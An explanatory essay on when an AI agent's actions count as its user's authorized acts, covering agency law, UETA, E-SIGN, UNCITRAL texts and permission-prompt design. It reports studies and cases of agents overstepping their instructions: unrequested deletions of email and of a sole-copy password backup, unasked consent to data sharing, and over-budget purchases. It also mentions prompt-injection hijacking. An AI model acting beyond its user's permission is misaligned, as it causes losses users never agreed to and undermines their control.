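# When an AI Agent's Action Carries Genuine User Authorization

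## Agents, users and the three questions about authorization

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to take actions on a user's behalf, such as sending email, deleting files, signing up for services and buying things with the user's card. Unlike earlier chatbots, which could recommend a hotel, an agent can book one, creating a contract that somebody has to pay for. When the result is unwelcome, users, merchants and banks argue over whether the user authorized the action, that is, gave permission for it. These disputes involve commercial law much older than the software, as well as how the software is designed to ask for permission and what it records as the answer.

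Agents exceed their permission fairly often, at least in tests. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 real cases of overstepping, expanded them into 286 tasks and ran four models on them in a simulated environment. In 19.2% of 6,864 runs, the agent did something outside what the user had assigned. Because every task was based on a known failure, this rate doesn't show how often agents overstep in everyday use. But it was at least 10.5% for every combination of model and surrounding software.

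### The parties to a purchase

Suppose a user, Ana, tells her agent to book a refundable return flight to Lisbon for at most $400, and it buys a non-refundable ticket for $460. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites a February 2025 *Washington Post* column about a real mishap, in which an agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs.

Besides Ana and the agent, the purchase involves the agent's provider, the company that offers the software and writes its terms of service. The airline is the merchant. When an agent posts a message or deletes a file, a platform such as an email service takes the merchant's place. Ana's bank issued the card and handles any dispute she raises about the charge. Ana, the provider, the airline and the bank can all own money, make contracts and be sued. The agent cannot, so one or more of the others must bear any loss.

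Payment engineers divide the roles more finely. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for agent purchases that grew out of work at Google, separates the shopping agent from the merchant, the merchant's payment processor and a "credential provider" that releases the means of payment. AP2's *Core concepts* gives a digital wallet as an example of a credential provider and adds two more roles, the card network and the issuing bank. The specification also defines a "trusted surface", the screen where the user reads a proposed purchase and consents to it. One company may fill several or all of these roles. A provider might run the agent, hold the card details and display the consent screen, which matters if Ana later says she never saw that screen.

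### From an instruction to a tool call

A language model on its own only produces text. To take actions such as searching the web, editing a file or submitting a payment, it needs tools, which are functions that another program runs for it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for a widely used coding agent, uses the word "harness" for the program that supplies the model's tools and manages its input.

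Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a cycle that starts when the harness sends the model the user's instruction and a list of available tools. The model replies with text, a request to call one or more tools, or both. The harness runs the requested tools and sends back the results, and the cycle repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool. For Ana's flight, the model might call tools to search for flights, check the fare rules, fill in a form with the name on her passport and make a payment. The one sentence she typed has to serve as permission for every call.

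A permission prompt asks the user to allow or refuse an action after the model requests it and before the harness executes it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a design in which a developer marks certain tools as needing approval. When the model requests one of these tools, the harness records an interruption instead of running it. The surrounding application then approves or rejects the pending call, and the run resumes from its saved state. After a refusal, according to Anthropic, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

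This mechanism doesn't guarantee that the answer comes from the user. OpenAI describes the reviewer as "a person or policy", and the sample program in its documentation prints a notice for each pending call, then approves the call without consulting anyone. The program is only a demonstration, but a developer could ship the same thing. According to Anthropic, the usual starting mode in recent versions of Claude Code has a classifier (a program that sorts actions into risky and acceptable) review most actions in the background and block the risky ones instead of asking. A log entry reading "approved" may therefore refer to a click by Ana, a rule she set last month, a classifier's decision or a line of a developer's code. AP2 is stricter and forbids the use of a language model in the trusted surface, because it treats the agent itself as a potential attacker.

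### Three questions

Ana's complaint about the $460 ticket raises three questions, and people often answer one of them as though it settled the rest.

Did Ana in fact authorize this purchase? The evidence is whatever passed between her and the software: her instruction, any click, and any rule she had set earlier.

Attribution is the lawyers' term for whether the law treats the purchase as hers in relation to the airline. It can depend on what the airline could see, and the airline could not see a private limit of $400.

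Who finally bears the loss? Ana might owe the airline the full fare but recover the money from her bank or the provider. Or the airline might have to refund a sale it made in good faith.

*Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.*, a 1917 case recounted in DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, shows that the three questions can have different answers. Edison's company hired singers for recitals that compared live performance with its recordings. The company had permitted its representative to hire them only on terms that tied their pay to each recital's revenue, but he promised them unconditional fees, as was standard in the music business. The singers knew nothing of the restriction. The court held the company to the promise, so the contracts bound the company even though it had not authorized them. The representative might still have had to bear some of the loss, because a human representative who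 exceeds instructions can forfeit pay or owe the principal damages.

DeMott also discusses a 2006 dispute in which authorization was again missing but the other two questions had the opposite answers. A man who held no position at Recovery Express, but had an email address at its domain, bought scrap railcars from CSX Transportation with a check for $115,757.36 that bounced. The court ruled that an email address was not enough to bind Recovery Express to the deal, so CSX could not shift its loss to the company.

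There may also be no loss to allocate. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some promotional emails. She loses nothing of value, so a safety test that counts only damage would pass the agent, even though she had not authorized it to archive or delete anything.

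Recent statements about agent purchases mostly concern who bears the loss. According to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026), a news report of November 24, the bank has updated its terms to make customers responsible for what their agents do with their money. Such a term is meant to allocate the loss in advance, though consumer-protection law may limit its effect, and it is not evidence that a particular customer wanted a particular ticket. Five days earlier, PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reported the opposite view from a New York enforcement attorney, who would put the loss on AI providers when their software exceeds its instructions. According to the same report, either rule faces a practical difficulty because a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized.

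Providers use their terms to shift responsibility to users. The law firm Proskauer found that the terms of early agent devices disclaimed responsibility for what the products did and had users agree to cover claims arising from the products' use. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* cautions that courts may refuse to enforce a disclaimer that puts all responsibility on the user. In Proskauer's account, a dispute over an agent's action begins between the user and the vendor, and the user seeks reimbursement from the developer afterwards. Whether the action is attributable to the user therefore tends to come up before who finally bears the loss, and a user held responsible to the vendor may still recover the loss from the developer.

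### Five ways to end up with the wrong ticket

Ana's instruction, the fare and the refund terms stay the same in each of these variants. The cause differs.

- The agent overreached: it found nothing suitable under $400 and bought the nearest thing.
- An outsider planted text on a travel page, and the text redirected the agent to this ticket.
- The agent or the airline made an error, such as misreading or misstating the fare rules.
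- The agent showed Ana the price and terms, and she clicked "approve" without reading them.
- The agent recorded an approval that Ana never gave, and bought the ticket on the strength of it.

These cases can look nearly identical to the airline, which sees a valid card, a passenger's name and a completed order. Most of the evidence that would distinguish them is in the agent's logs, which the provider may control. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when outsiders planted instructions, known as malicious injections (17.6%).

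### Agency, and why software falls outside it

The common law has long-established rules for people who act through others, and the industry's use of the word "agent" makes it tempting to apply them directly. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US case law, defines agency as a relationship between two persons. The principal shows assent that the agent shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents to do so. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent owes the principal loyalty. DeMott and Tan (2025), whose summary covers English as well as US law, likewise describe agency as a consensual relationship that gives one person power to change another's legal position.

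An agency relationship requires every one of these elements. In *Batzel v. Smith*, one of the cases DeMott reviews, a sponsor had given $8,000 to a website whose operator published an allegedly defamatory message. The operator was not the sponsor's agent because the sponsor had no right to control what the operator published, so the sponsor was not liable for the publication.

Ana easily meets her side of the definition, because she assented to having something act for her and could stop it. The harder question is whether a program can be her agent. DeMott explains that only a person can be a principal or an agent, and that a person in this context is someone or something that can hold rights and owe obligations. That includes corporations but not computer programs, which the common law treats as instruments of whoever uses them, like typewriters or fax machines. Desai and Riedl reach the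 same conclusion because software cannot consent to serve anyone. They add that the legal penalties for disloyal human agents would not deter a program. A legislature could remove DeMott's objection by granting programs legal personality, as legislatures have done for companies, but that would not make the penalties a deterrent.

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1999), the main US state law on electronic contracts, takes the same view. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing each action, but its definition of "person" does not include programs. The official comment calls the electronic agent a tool and reasons that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own.

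This classification can hurt the user. If Ana had sent a human assistant who overspent, she could at least have argued that the assistant went beyond the job. DeMott rejects the parallel for software, and treats the user of a malfunctioning program like the user of any other faulty instrument, even if nobody foresaw the fault, rather than like the employer of someone off on a frolic. Air Canada met a similar difficulty when its chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available. The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024, as Desai and Riedl report.

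Not everyone accepts this classification. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computer science magazine, proposes treating sufficiently sophisticated programs as legal agents of the people who use them. It aims to protect those people and the third parties they deal with by applying the established law on when a representative's act binds a principal. Ana could then argue that the ticket was outside the agent's authority, but she would still have no one new to sue, since the agent has no money. Kolt (2026) finds agency law useful for identifying what can go wrong between user and agent, but doubts that its usual remedies (incentives, monitoring, enforcement) will work on systems that act very fast and make decisions people cannot interpret. Agency law seems most useful here as an analogy. Its tests of authority help in interpreting Ana's instruction, even though the software is not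 a party to the relationship.

The 1999 drafters assumed programs that could act only within preset instructions, but they acknowledged in their comment that artificial intelligence might one day produce electronic agents able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically". Courts may then, they wrote, construe the definition to recognize the new capabilities. An agent that decides for itself how to turn a one-sentence request into a paid ticket is much closer to that description than to the ordering systems of 1999.

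## When the law treats a machine's act as its user's

Suppose the airline holds Ana to the $460 ticket. She typed one sentence and never saw the order, and the airline's booking website took the money with nobody watching. If a contract needs an agreement between people, it isn't obvious where that agreement is.

Commercial law generally treats a program's act as the act of the person using it, so a contract can form even if no human is present at the moment of sale. The rule is simple, but justifying it is much harder. The statutes that contain it also leave several difficult questions to other law, and courts have not yet resolved those questions for AI agents.

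### An insurance policy issued by a computer

In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Bockhorst* (1972), decided by the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, an insurer tried to disown a policy reinstatement issued by its computer. Alfred Bockhorst let his car insurance lapse in August 1969. At about 12:45 a.m. on October 4, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he mailed a check for six months of premiums, then told State Farm's local representative about the accident. The representative forwarded the check without mentioning the accident or what time he had received the payment. By October 6, an adjuster and a claims superintendent knew about the accident and doubted that Bockhorst had coverage. But another division fed the check into a computer, which reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. on October 4, about 44 minutes before the accident.

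State Farm argued that it had never knowingly given up its right to refuse coverage, because the policy's reinstatement was the unavoidable output of a machine. The court disagreed. The judge wrote that "[i]f the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," and the company had to honor the policy.

That remark is broader than the decision required. The court could trace the wrong starting time to particular human omissions. Bockhorst had concealed nothing, employees knew the facts before the notice went out, and the company then waited more than a month to tell him that he had no coverage. The court relied on waiver, the intentional giving up of a known right, and found it by combining what some employees knew with what the computer did. In Ana's case, no person knew that the agent was about to exceed her limit, and no one had left out a fact that would have stopped it. *Bockhorst*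 is good authority for holding a company to the output of a machine that worked as people had set it up, but weaker authority on output that nobody chose.

### The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, step by step

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) turned the idea into a general rule. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted it in 1999 as a model for state legislatures. According to Proskauer, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. State versions can follow the model closely, as in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, which repeats the model's section 14 almost word for word.

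UETA covers only "transactions", which are dealings between two or more persons in business, consumer or governmental affairs, and only if the parties have agreed to deal electronically. A court can infer that agreement from the circumstances. Ana's ticket purchase qualifies, but an agent that deletes its user's own old emails is not dealing with anyone, so UETA has no rule for it. UETA also excludes transactions governed by the parts of the Uniform Commercial Code on checks and bank transfers, so a dispute about payment may fall under different law even where UETA helps establish the purchase contract.

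Section 2 defines an electronic agent as a program that acts "without review or action by an individual", and the definition covers programs used by buyers as well as sellers. In one of the drafters' examples, a customer orders from a bookseller's website and the website confirms the order, so only the bookseller acts through a machine. In another, a carmaker's computer orders parts and the supplier's computer accepts the order. Ana's purchase is like the carmaker's, with an airline's booking system in place of the supplier's computer.

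If Ana had approved this exact ticket on her screen, a person would have reviewed the action. The drafters' comment treats a customer's click on "I agree" at the end of a web order as the customer's own electronic signature, if the customer means to sign. The airline could rely on her click and would have less need for a rule about machines. A permission she set last month is different because she reviewed a class of actions, not this one. Under the drafters' examples, a computer that orders stock within limits set in advance is still an electronic agent.

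Section 9(a) attributes an electronic record or signature to a person "if it was the act of the person". According to the comment, a person's actions include those of human representatives and those of an electronic agent, which it again calls the person's tool. Without that explanation, the section would seem to assume the answer, since Ana's complaint is that the act wasn't hers. The drafters give three cases in which an order is attributable to a person: she types her name on an emailed order, an employee with authority types it for her, or her computer issues the order when stock reaches a programmed level. The section allows any kind of evidence on whether the order came from her or her tool, including the security procedures discussed later.

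According to the comment, section 9(a) prevents anyone from attributing a record to the machine instead of the person "operating or programing" it. In the stock-ordering example, the same business operates the computer and decides how to program it. With a consumer's AI agent, Ana operates the software but the provider built it. The drafters' introduction describes machines as binding "the user of the machine", which suggests Ana. But the introduction and the comments are guidance for courts, and the text that legislatures enacted doesn't specify whether the record is hers or the provider's.

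Under section 9(b), the effect of an attributed record depends on the context, including any agreement between the parties. Attributing an order to Ana therefore doesn't by itself determine what she owes.

Under section 14, two electronic agents may form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. An electronic agent and an individual may also form one. According to the comment, a lack of human intent at the time doesn't prevent a contract, because "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine". Ana therefore can't avoid the contract merely by proving that she was asleep when the agent bought the ticket. But section 14 removes only that objection. The airline still has to show an offer and an acceptance, and ordinary contract law determines the terms.

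The drafters wrote that the Act makes clear that a machine's actions bind its user. This is in some tension with their statement that whether a record is attributable to a person "is left to law outside this Act". They most likely thought the outside law already gave the answer. It did for a computer reordering parts, and the comment says so about each of its three cases, but the outside law is much less settled for an agent that ignores a spending limit.

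### What "legally attributable" leaves open

Congress passed a federal counterpart, E-SIGN, in 2000. Under the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because electronic agents took part in forming it, provided the electronic agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Code's definition of electronic agent closely follows UETA's but depends on whether an individual reviewed the action "at the time", so permission given in advance clearly doesn't exclude a program.

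None of E-SIGN's thirteen definitions covers "attributable". The act otherwise preserves existing rules about people's rights and obligations, and it lets a state that has adopted UETA apply UETA's rules instead. Someone looking for the meaning of the condition would therefore turn to state law and section 9(a) of UETA, whose drafters say the answer lies in law outside UETA. According to TinyFish, a company that makes web agents, a Senate report on an earlier version of the bill likewise left attribution to existing common law.

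So E-SIGN doesn't settle whether "the person to be bound" by an agent's purchase is the user, the provider or, when an employee runs the agent at work, the employer. Nor does it settle whether an action still counts as the user's after the agent has departed from its instructions or an outsider has taken control of it. Under the same federal sentence, a court can protect Ana by holding that the purchase was never legally attributable to her, or protect the airline by attributing the purchase to her as the act of her tool and leaving her to find some other defense.

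### The international texts

The 2005 UN Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts has a rule much like section 14 of UETA. Under article 12, a court may not deny a contract validity or enforceability solely because no natural person reviewed each action of the automated systems involved, or the resulting contract. The Convention excludes purchases for personal, family or household purposes, so it wouldn't cover Ana's holiday. Article 12 also covers only validity and enforceability, and has no rule about whose act the machine's message was.

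Article 7 of the 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting contains a rule for when a machine's act is treated as its user's. UNCITRAL (2025), the UN commission on international trade law, published the text with an official guide. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. The Model Law expressly covers systems that operate in a "non-deterministic manner", which fits language models because their output can differ from one run to the next.

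Article 7 applies any procedure for attribution that the parties have agreed on, for example in a long-term contract or by accepting the rules of a platform where both trade. Otherwise, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The guide explains that this is the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. A court may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the action, who benefited, the type of contract, and what is customary in the trade or between the parties. The person need not know about each operation the system carries out, and a court need not determine the person's actual state of mind.

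Most of these factors point to Ana, who started the agent, set its budget and would have taken the flight. But the provider had more control over how the agent behaved, and the guide doesn't rank the factors. The UNCITRAL guide does acknowledge the three-sided arrangement that UETA's drafters didn't address. Earlier UN texts assumed that the parties, or people working for them, programmed or operated the systems. The Model Law assumes that the parties may also use systems run by third parties, over which they have limited control. It still attributes a system's actions to the person using it, and doesn't affect any claim that person has against the provider.

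Under Article 7, a user also cannot defeat attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. But the guide uses "attribution" narrowly, to mean linking the output to a person rather than to the machine. Attribution doesn't decide who pays or verify who sent a message. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on how to determine what a user intended or knew, perhaps from the system's design and the circumstances in which the user deployed it, but left the matter to judges.

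Businesses can set their own rule by contract instead of waiting for legislation. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) offer terms for this in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, prepared for the European Law Institute in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The text is a working draft of May 28, 2026, which the institute's governing bodies have not approved, and it covers only contracts between businesses. The terms start from the rule that each party bears the legal effects of what its own system does, and the parties choose how to treat an "unexpected outcome".

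Suppose a restaurant chain's purchasing system has a limit of $400 per order but places an order for $460. Under one definition in the draft, the order is unexpected only if it falls outside limits written into the contract with the supplier. Under another, the test is what the parties could reasonably expect of such a system. Under a third, the test is whether the order falls outside limits the chain itself set in accordance with the contract, so the supplier might bear a risk it had no way of knowing about.

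The draft has four alternatives for what happens next. Under one, the chain escapes the order automatically. Under another, it must object promptly, and the two sides then review the order and may agree to set it aside. A third lets the chain choose between keeping the order and rejecting it by prompt notice. Under the fourth, the chain loses all protection if its notice is late. Letting the chain choose is risky for the supplier, because the chain could keep an unexpected bargain and reject an unexpected loss. Requiring prompt notice limits this risk but doesn't remove it.

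### Why the user? The tool theory

All these texts tend to make the user responsible for the machine's act, but for different reasons, and the reason matters when an agent does something its user never wanted. UETA's drafters relied on the tool argument mentioned earlier, which has three premises.

1. A program has no will of its own.
2. Whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for its results.
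3. The intention needed for a contract comes from the programming and use of the tool.

The Model Law's guide also accepts the first premise and describes automated systems as tools without independent will or legal personality. The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on treating software as a person, and because merchants can accept orders without investigating anyone's software.

The third premise is the weak one because the drafters assumed preset programming, which doesn't describe Ana's agent. When a business programs its computer to order more bolts once stock falls below 500, it has decided in advance to buy those bolts, and the program records that decision. No one decided in advance that Ana would buy a non-refundable ticket for $460. She had given the opposite instruction, and the provider's engineers didn't know about her trip.

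Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the 'Objective' Theory of Contracts*, goes further and argues that a language model's words don't show agreement as a person's do, even though courts usually judge agreement by outward signs. According to the contracts newsletter profhoffman's account of the argument, words that come from no mind communicate nothing, just as clouds that happen to form a sentence communicate nothing. The usual reasons for enforcing promises, such as autonomy and reliance, also refer to what people think and want. On this view, outward signs matter as evidence of real intentions, so they serve no purpose when there are no intentions behind them.

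Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, take the other side. According to the law firm Jones Walker's summary, they argue that courts have never observed anyone's intent directly. Courts infer it from conduct and impute it to corporations, which have no minds, so a machine's autonomy doesn't rule out finding intent. Toomey's objection also seems less damaging to the tool theory than to the idea of contracts between machines alone. It concerns output "entirely disconnected from subjective intent", and Ana did intend to buy a flight to Lisbon. But she didn't intend every part of the deal, and the tool theory offers no way to separate the parts she intended from those she didn't.

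### The agency theory

The law of agency can separate them by the power the principal gave. On this argument, when Ana decided to let something act for her, she gave it a power to deal with others. If it makes a deal with the airline within that power, the deal binds her. The theory doesn't require an intention to buy this particular ticket, in the programming or anywhere else.

One objection, already noted, is that a program can't consent to act for anyone. Kerr (1999) argues in *Spirits in the Material World* that whether the user is bound to a third party depends on the user having conferred authority, and the device's consent is irrelevant. This seems right on that question. Consent matters for the duties that a human representative owes to the principal, and the airline's claim against Ana doesn't depend on those duties.

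That concession leaves a harder problem. If Ana's private limit defines the agent's power, the $460 ticket exceeds that power, and the airline loses unless another rule protects it. A merchant can often sue a human representative who lacked authority, but here the airline has no such person to sue. If courts instead ignore private limits whenever the representative is a program, the theory produces the same results as the tool theory and loses the feature that made it worth adopting. A workable version has to specify which limits count against which merchants.

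Reagle (1999), in *Agent*, examined how a program might fail its user. He thought lawyers were wrong to focus on whether the program could be an agent in law. The user's instructions might be ambiguous, the program might capture clear instructions badly, or it might follow good instructions to a poor result. He used the example of a program that accepted or refused websites' privacy terms on a user's behalf. A website receiving an acceptance would not know whether the user had just answered a prompt or the program had applied her stored preferences. A merchant dealing with an AI agent today is often in the same position, which limits how much the merchant can be expected to know about the agent's authority under any theory.

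### The risk theory

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) reaches a similar result without looking for the user's intention in the machine.

1. AI programs lack intentions, so rules that depend on the actor's intention might leave nobody responsible for them.
2. The law already has two ways to deal with absent or hidden intentions. It can ascribe an intention to someone, or judge conduct by an external standard such as reasonable care.
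3. People should not get a lighter duty by using a program in place of a human representative.
4. The people and companies that design and use AI programs create the risks, and so they should bear the costs.

In their view, someone whose AI agent makes a contract therefore can't object that he didn't know what the agent was doing. They cite Connecticut's version of section 14 in support. They also say that the program gets no allowance for an innocent state of mind. Some rules, such as those on defaming public figures, depend on what the speaker actually knew, because a stricter rule would frighten people out of speaking freely. That reason doesn't apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened.

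The main objection is that some users could do little about the risk. The Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *How Should AI Liability Work* asks whether individuals and small businesses with little technical knowledge should bear all these losses. One of its examples is a prompt injection attack, like the planted text on Ana's travel page.

Ayres and Balkin have a partial answer, because they would also hold designers to a duty of reasonable design and make companies that host AI programs responsible for foreseeable harm. Ana could owe the airline its fare and still have a claim against her provider. But their rule for contracts is stricter than most of their rules for harm. A user would be bound by the contract even after choosing a well-tested agent and setting a clear limit, whereas a designer who took reasonable care might escape liability for a model's false statement.

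To justify that difference, the theory also needs the premise that the user can control the risk better than the merchant can. This is plausible for spending limits, which Ana can set and the airline can't see. It is much less plausible when the planted text was on the airline's own website.

### Four defenses proposed in 1999

These objections were known when UETA was being drafted. TinyFish describes a preliminary memorandum to the drafters in which a working group proposed treating an electronic agent's operations as the user's acts but keeping four defenses: lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and unpredictable operation.

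The list closely matches what could go wrong for Ana. She would plead lack of authority if the agent bought the nearest thing instead of what she wanted, and malfunction if it misread the fare rules. Planted text on a travel page is a form of hijacking.

UETA contains no such list, but the comment to section 9 lets a person contest attribution by proving "fraud, forgery, or other invalidating cause", and the comment to section 14 leaves the law of mistake in place. Some of the four defenses may therefore still be available, but the user has to find a legal doctrine that supports them.

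Hijacking is the strongest candidate for a separate defense, because the outsider's purpose has replaced the user's, but the defense would often leave an equally innocent merchant with the loss. A defense of unpredictable operation would be the hardest to limit. In 1999, the term described a malfunctioning program. Language models are somewhat unpredictable even when they work normally, so a user could raise the defense against almost any purchase she regretted. Merchants would probably respond by refusing orders from agents or by demanding proof of the user's approval first.

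### What remains after attribution

Even if a court attributes the purchase to Ana, it still has to decide whether the agent acted within her instructions. TinyFish reports an experiment in which researchers asked an agent to subscribe to a creator on a mock website. The agent concluded that it also had to agree to share the user's data for personalized advertising, and it did so without asking the user. Both clicks came from the same tool in the same session, so any rule that attributes one to the user will probably attribute the other, even though the user authorized only the subscription. Article 7 of the Model Law allows for this mismatch by leaving the legal consequences of attribution to other rules, and section 9(b) of UETA does much the same.

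The law can attribute an order for ten tickets to Ana and still let her cancel it as a mistake, under general contract law or special provisions such as section 10 of UETA and the optional article 8 of the Model Law.

It also doesn't make the contract valid. UETA, E-SIGN and the UN texts forbid a court to reject a contract *solely* because a machine made it, but the contract can still be invalid for any other legal reason. Under section 8 of UETA, for example, a merchant can't enforce an electronic record against a customer if the merchant stopped the customer from storing or printing it.

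When a law entitles a consumer to information in writing, E-SIGN lets a merchant supply it electronically only after she consents in a way that "reasonably demonstrates" that she can open it. If Ana's agent gives that consent, it shows that the agent can open the file, but it may not show that Ana can. Under another provision of the U.S. Code, however, the lack of such a demonstration is not enough by itself to invalidate the contract, so Ana's ticket purchase could still be valid even if the airline failed to give her a disclosure she was owed.

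## What a user's instructions authorize, and when the user is bound beyond them

Even if the $460 ticket counts as Ana's act, she may not have authorized it. Agency law has long addressed how much power an instruction gives an agent. Actual authority is the power the principal, here Ana, gave the agent. Apparent authority can bind her to more than that, because of what she led the other party to believe. She can also ratify an unauthorized act by approving it afterwards.

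Courts developed these rules for human representatives. As of October 2025, they had not yet applied them to autonomous AI systems, according to *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, rather than a set of rules for software. This approach works well for questions of scope, because what Ana's sentence permits doesn't depend on whether a person or a program reads it.

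### Actual authority

Section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives the basic test. A representative has actual authority if, when he acts, he reasonably believes, in accordance with what the principal has communicated to him, that the principal wants him to act that way. Ana's later regret is therefore irrelevant, as are any wishes she never expressed, unless her representative could have inferred them.

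The human test requires that the representative hold the belief and that the belief be reasonable. It's doubtful that a program holds beliefs in the sense the drafters meant, but the reasonableness requirement is easy to apply to one. We can ask what a reasonable person would have thought Ana wanted done if they had received her instruction and known whatever the agent had access to.

Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), an online law textbook, sets out section 2.02, which explains how to interpret a principal's instructions. If the representative knows what the principal means by a phrase, that meaning governs. Otherwise, he must read it as a reasonable person in his position would, given the context and his duty of loyalty. Suppose Ana told her AI agent in March that by "flexible" she means refundable, and the software stored this. If she asks for a flexible ticket in June, her instruction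 doesn't authorize a changeable but non-refundable one, even though many travelers would call it flexible.

Actual authority can be express, covering what the principal directed, or implied, covering acts "necessary or incidental" to it. In the casebook's example, someone whose job is to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf, but may not sell a house. Ana's request to buy a ticket likewise implies permission to enter the name on her passport and pay with her card.

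An instruction to book a flight normally implies permission to accept the airline's standard terms. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which roofers ordered, opened and installed shingles for homeowners, and the packages had contract terms printed on them. The court held the homeowners to those terms because the roofers' authority to buy shingles included authority to accept the conditions of sale.

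Authority to make a purchase doesn't extend to every term the seller attaches. Open Casebook gives the example of a man who sends a representative to buy some first-edition gaming books. The seller, his enemy from junior high, slips in a clause requiring arbitration of any claims over the bullying the buyer suffered there. The representative has authority to sign a purchase contract, but not one with that clause. In an actual case decided in 2018, an attorney engaged for tax and estate planning signed an arbitration agreement inside a hospital admission form, and the court held that he lacked authority to do so. An AI agent can easily make this kind of mistake on a checkout page, since a box accepting the fare conditions and a box consenting to the sale of personal data may look much the same to it.

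### Vague instructions

"Clean up my inbox" describes a result and leaves the means open. A reasonable assistant would take it to cover archiving old newsletters and probably deleting obvious spam, but not deleting three years of emails from a landlord or answering any of them. Reasonable assistants would disagree about much of the mail that falls between these cases.

Whether a step can be undone seems important here, although section 2.02 doesn't mention it. If the assistant archives the wrong message, Ana can find it again, but permanently deleting it may destroy her only copy. An assistant who knows this and owes her loyalty has a good reason to read the instruction narrowly for deletions and more broadly for archiving. He can also ask her, which is a small inconvenience compared with losing the letters.

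In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) casually asked four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two files were plainly trash, two belonged to the project, and the fifth was an old-looking backup that held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three agents deleted the backup. A reasonable person who opened the file, or even recognized its type from the name, would have asked before deleting it, although the request didn't mention the backup and could be read as leaving the choice to the agent.

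Vagueness can also work against the user. If an instruction has two reasonable readings, a representative who acts on either has actual authority, even if the principal meant the other. On a Wednesday, Ana writes "get me to Lisbon next Friday", meaning the Friday of the following week, and the agent books a flight for two days later. She probably authorized that booking, unless something in her calendar pointed to the later date. She may have made a mistake, but separate rules govern mistakes.

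Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, another law firm's note, describes a ticket that satisfies every preference the user entered but gives her a one-hour connection in which to clear customs and recheck her bags. Goodwin suggests that she could dispute the purchase because a ticket must be usable in practice. She'd have a strong case, since nobody who asks for a flight wants a connection they are likely to miss. But a user can also think of implied conditions afterwards, when she has found a cheaper fare or changed her plans. Section 2.01 offers some protection against this, because the condition must have been apparent when the agent acted.

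The overreach version of Ana's purchase is much easier to decide, because a non-refundable ticket for $460 broke two express limits. Under section 2.02, a representative's understanding of the principal's objectives must accord with what the principal said. Ana had said what the trip was worth to her, so her wish to reach Lisbon did not authorize the purchase, even if this ticket was the closest available option. The agent could have kept looking or reported that it had failed. If she had written "around $400", the price would arguably have been acceptable, but the ticket would still have broken her requirement that it be refundable.

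Authority can also end before the agent uses it. Under section 3.09, it ends when circumstances should lead the representative to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If Ana plans to fly to a conference and the agent reads an email canceling the conference, it is no longer authorized to buy even a refundable $390 ticket. Ana can also revoke her permission under section 3.10, which takes effect when the representative has notice. For software, it's unclear whether the agent has notice when the harness receives her "stop" or when the model next reads its messages. The earlier moment seems fairer, because the provider designed the delay and Ana can't shorten it.

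### Ability and permission

An agent can usually do far more than its user has asked. Email services tend to grant access by broad category, so a program that can move messages may also be able to delete them, and a saved card works for any purchase up to the credit limit. Users grant this access once and then give many separate instructions. The access has to be wide enough for all of them, so it can't show what any one instruction permitted.

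Zhang and colleagues designed their tests to treat an agent's ability to delete files in a workspace as separate from permission to delete them. In conventional software, ability and permission largely coincide, because an administrator writes rules about who may do what and the system enforces them. A user gives an AI agent permission in an ordinary sentence, and often nothing in the software enforces it.

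The same gap appears in disputes over evidence. A correct password or card number helps to establish whose account was used. But *The Authority Problem*, an article by the law firm FBT Gibbons, states that an authenticated transaction "is not necessarily an authorized one". The airline's record of a valid login doesn't show whether Ana set a limit of $400, a limit of $4,000 or no limit at all.

A user's permission may not give an agent the right to act on a merchant's website if the merchant objects. FBT Gibbons' *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* reports that a court issued a preliminary injunction in March 2026 in Amazon's suit against the AI company Perplexity. The court found that Perplexity's shopping agent may have violated federal hacking law by acting on Amazon's site despite Amazon's express prohibition, even though its users had authorized it to act.

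### How often agents exceed their instructions

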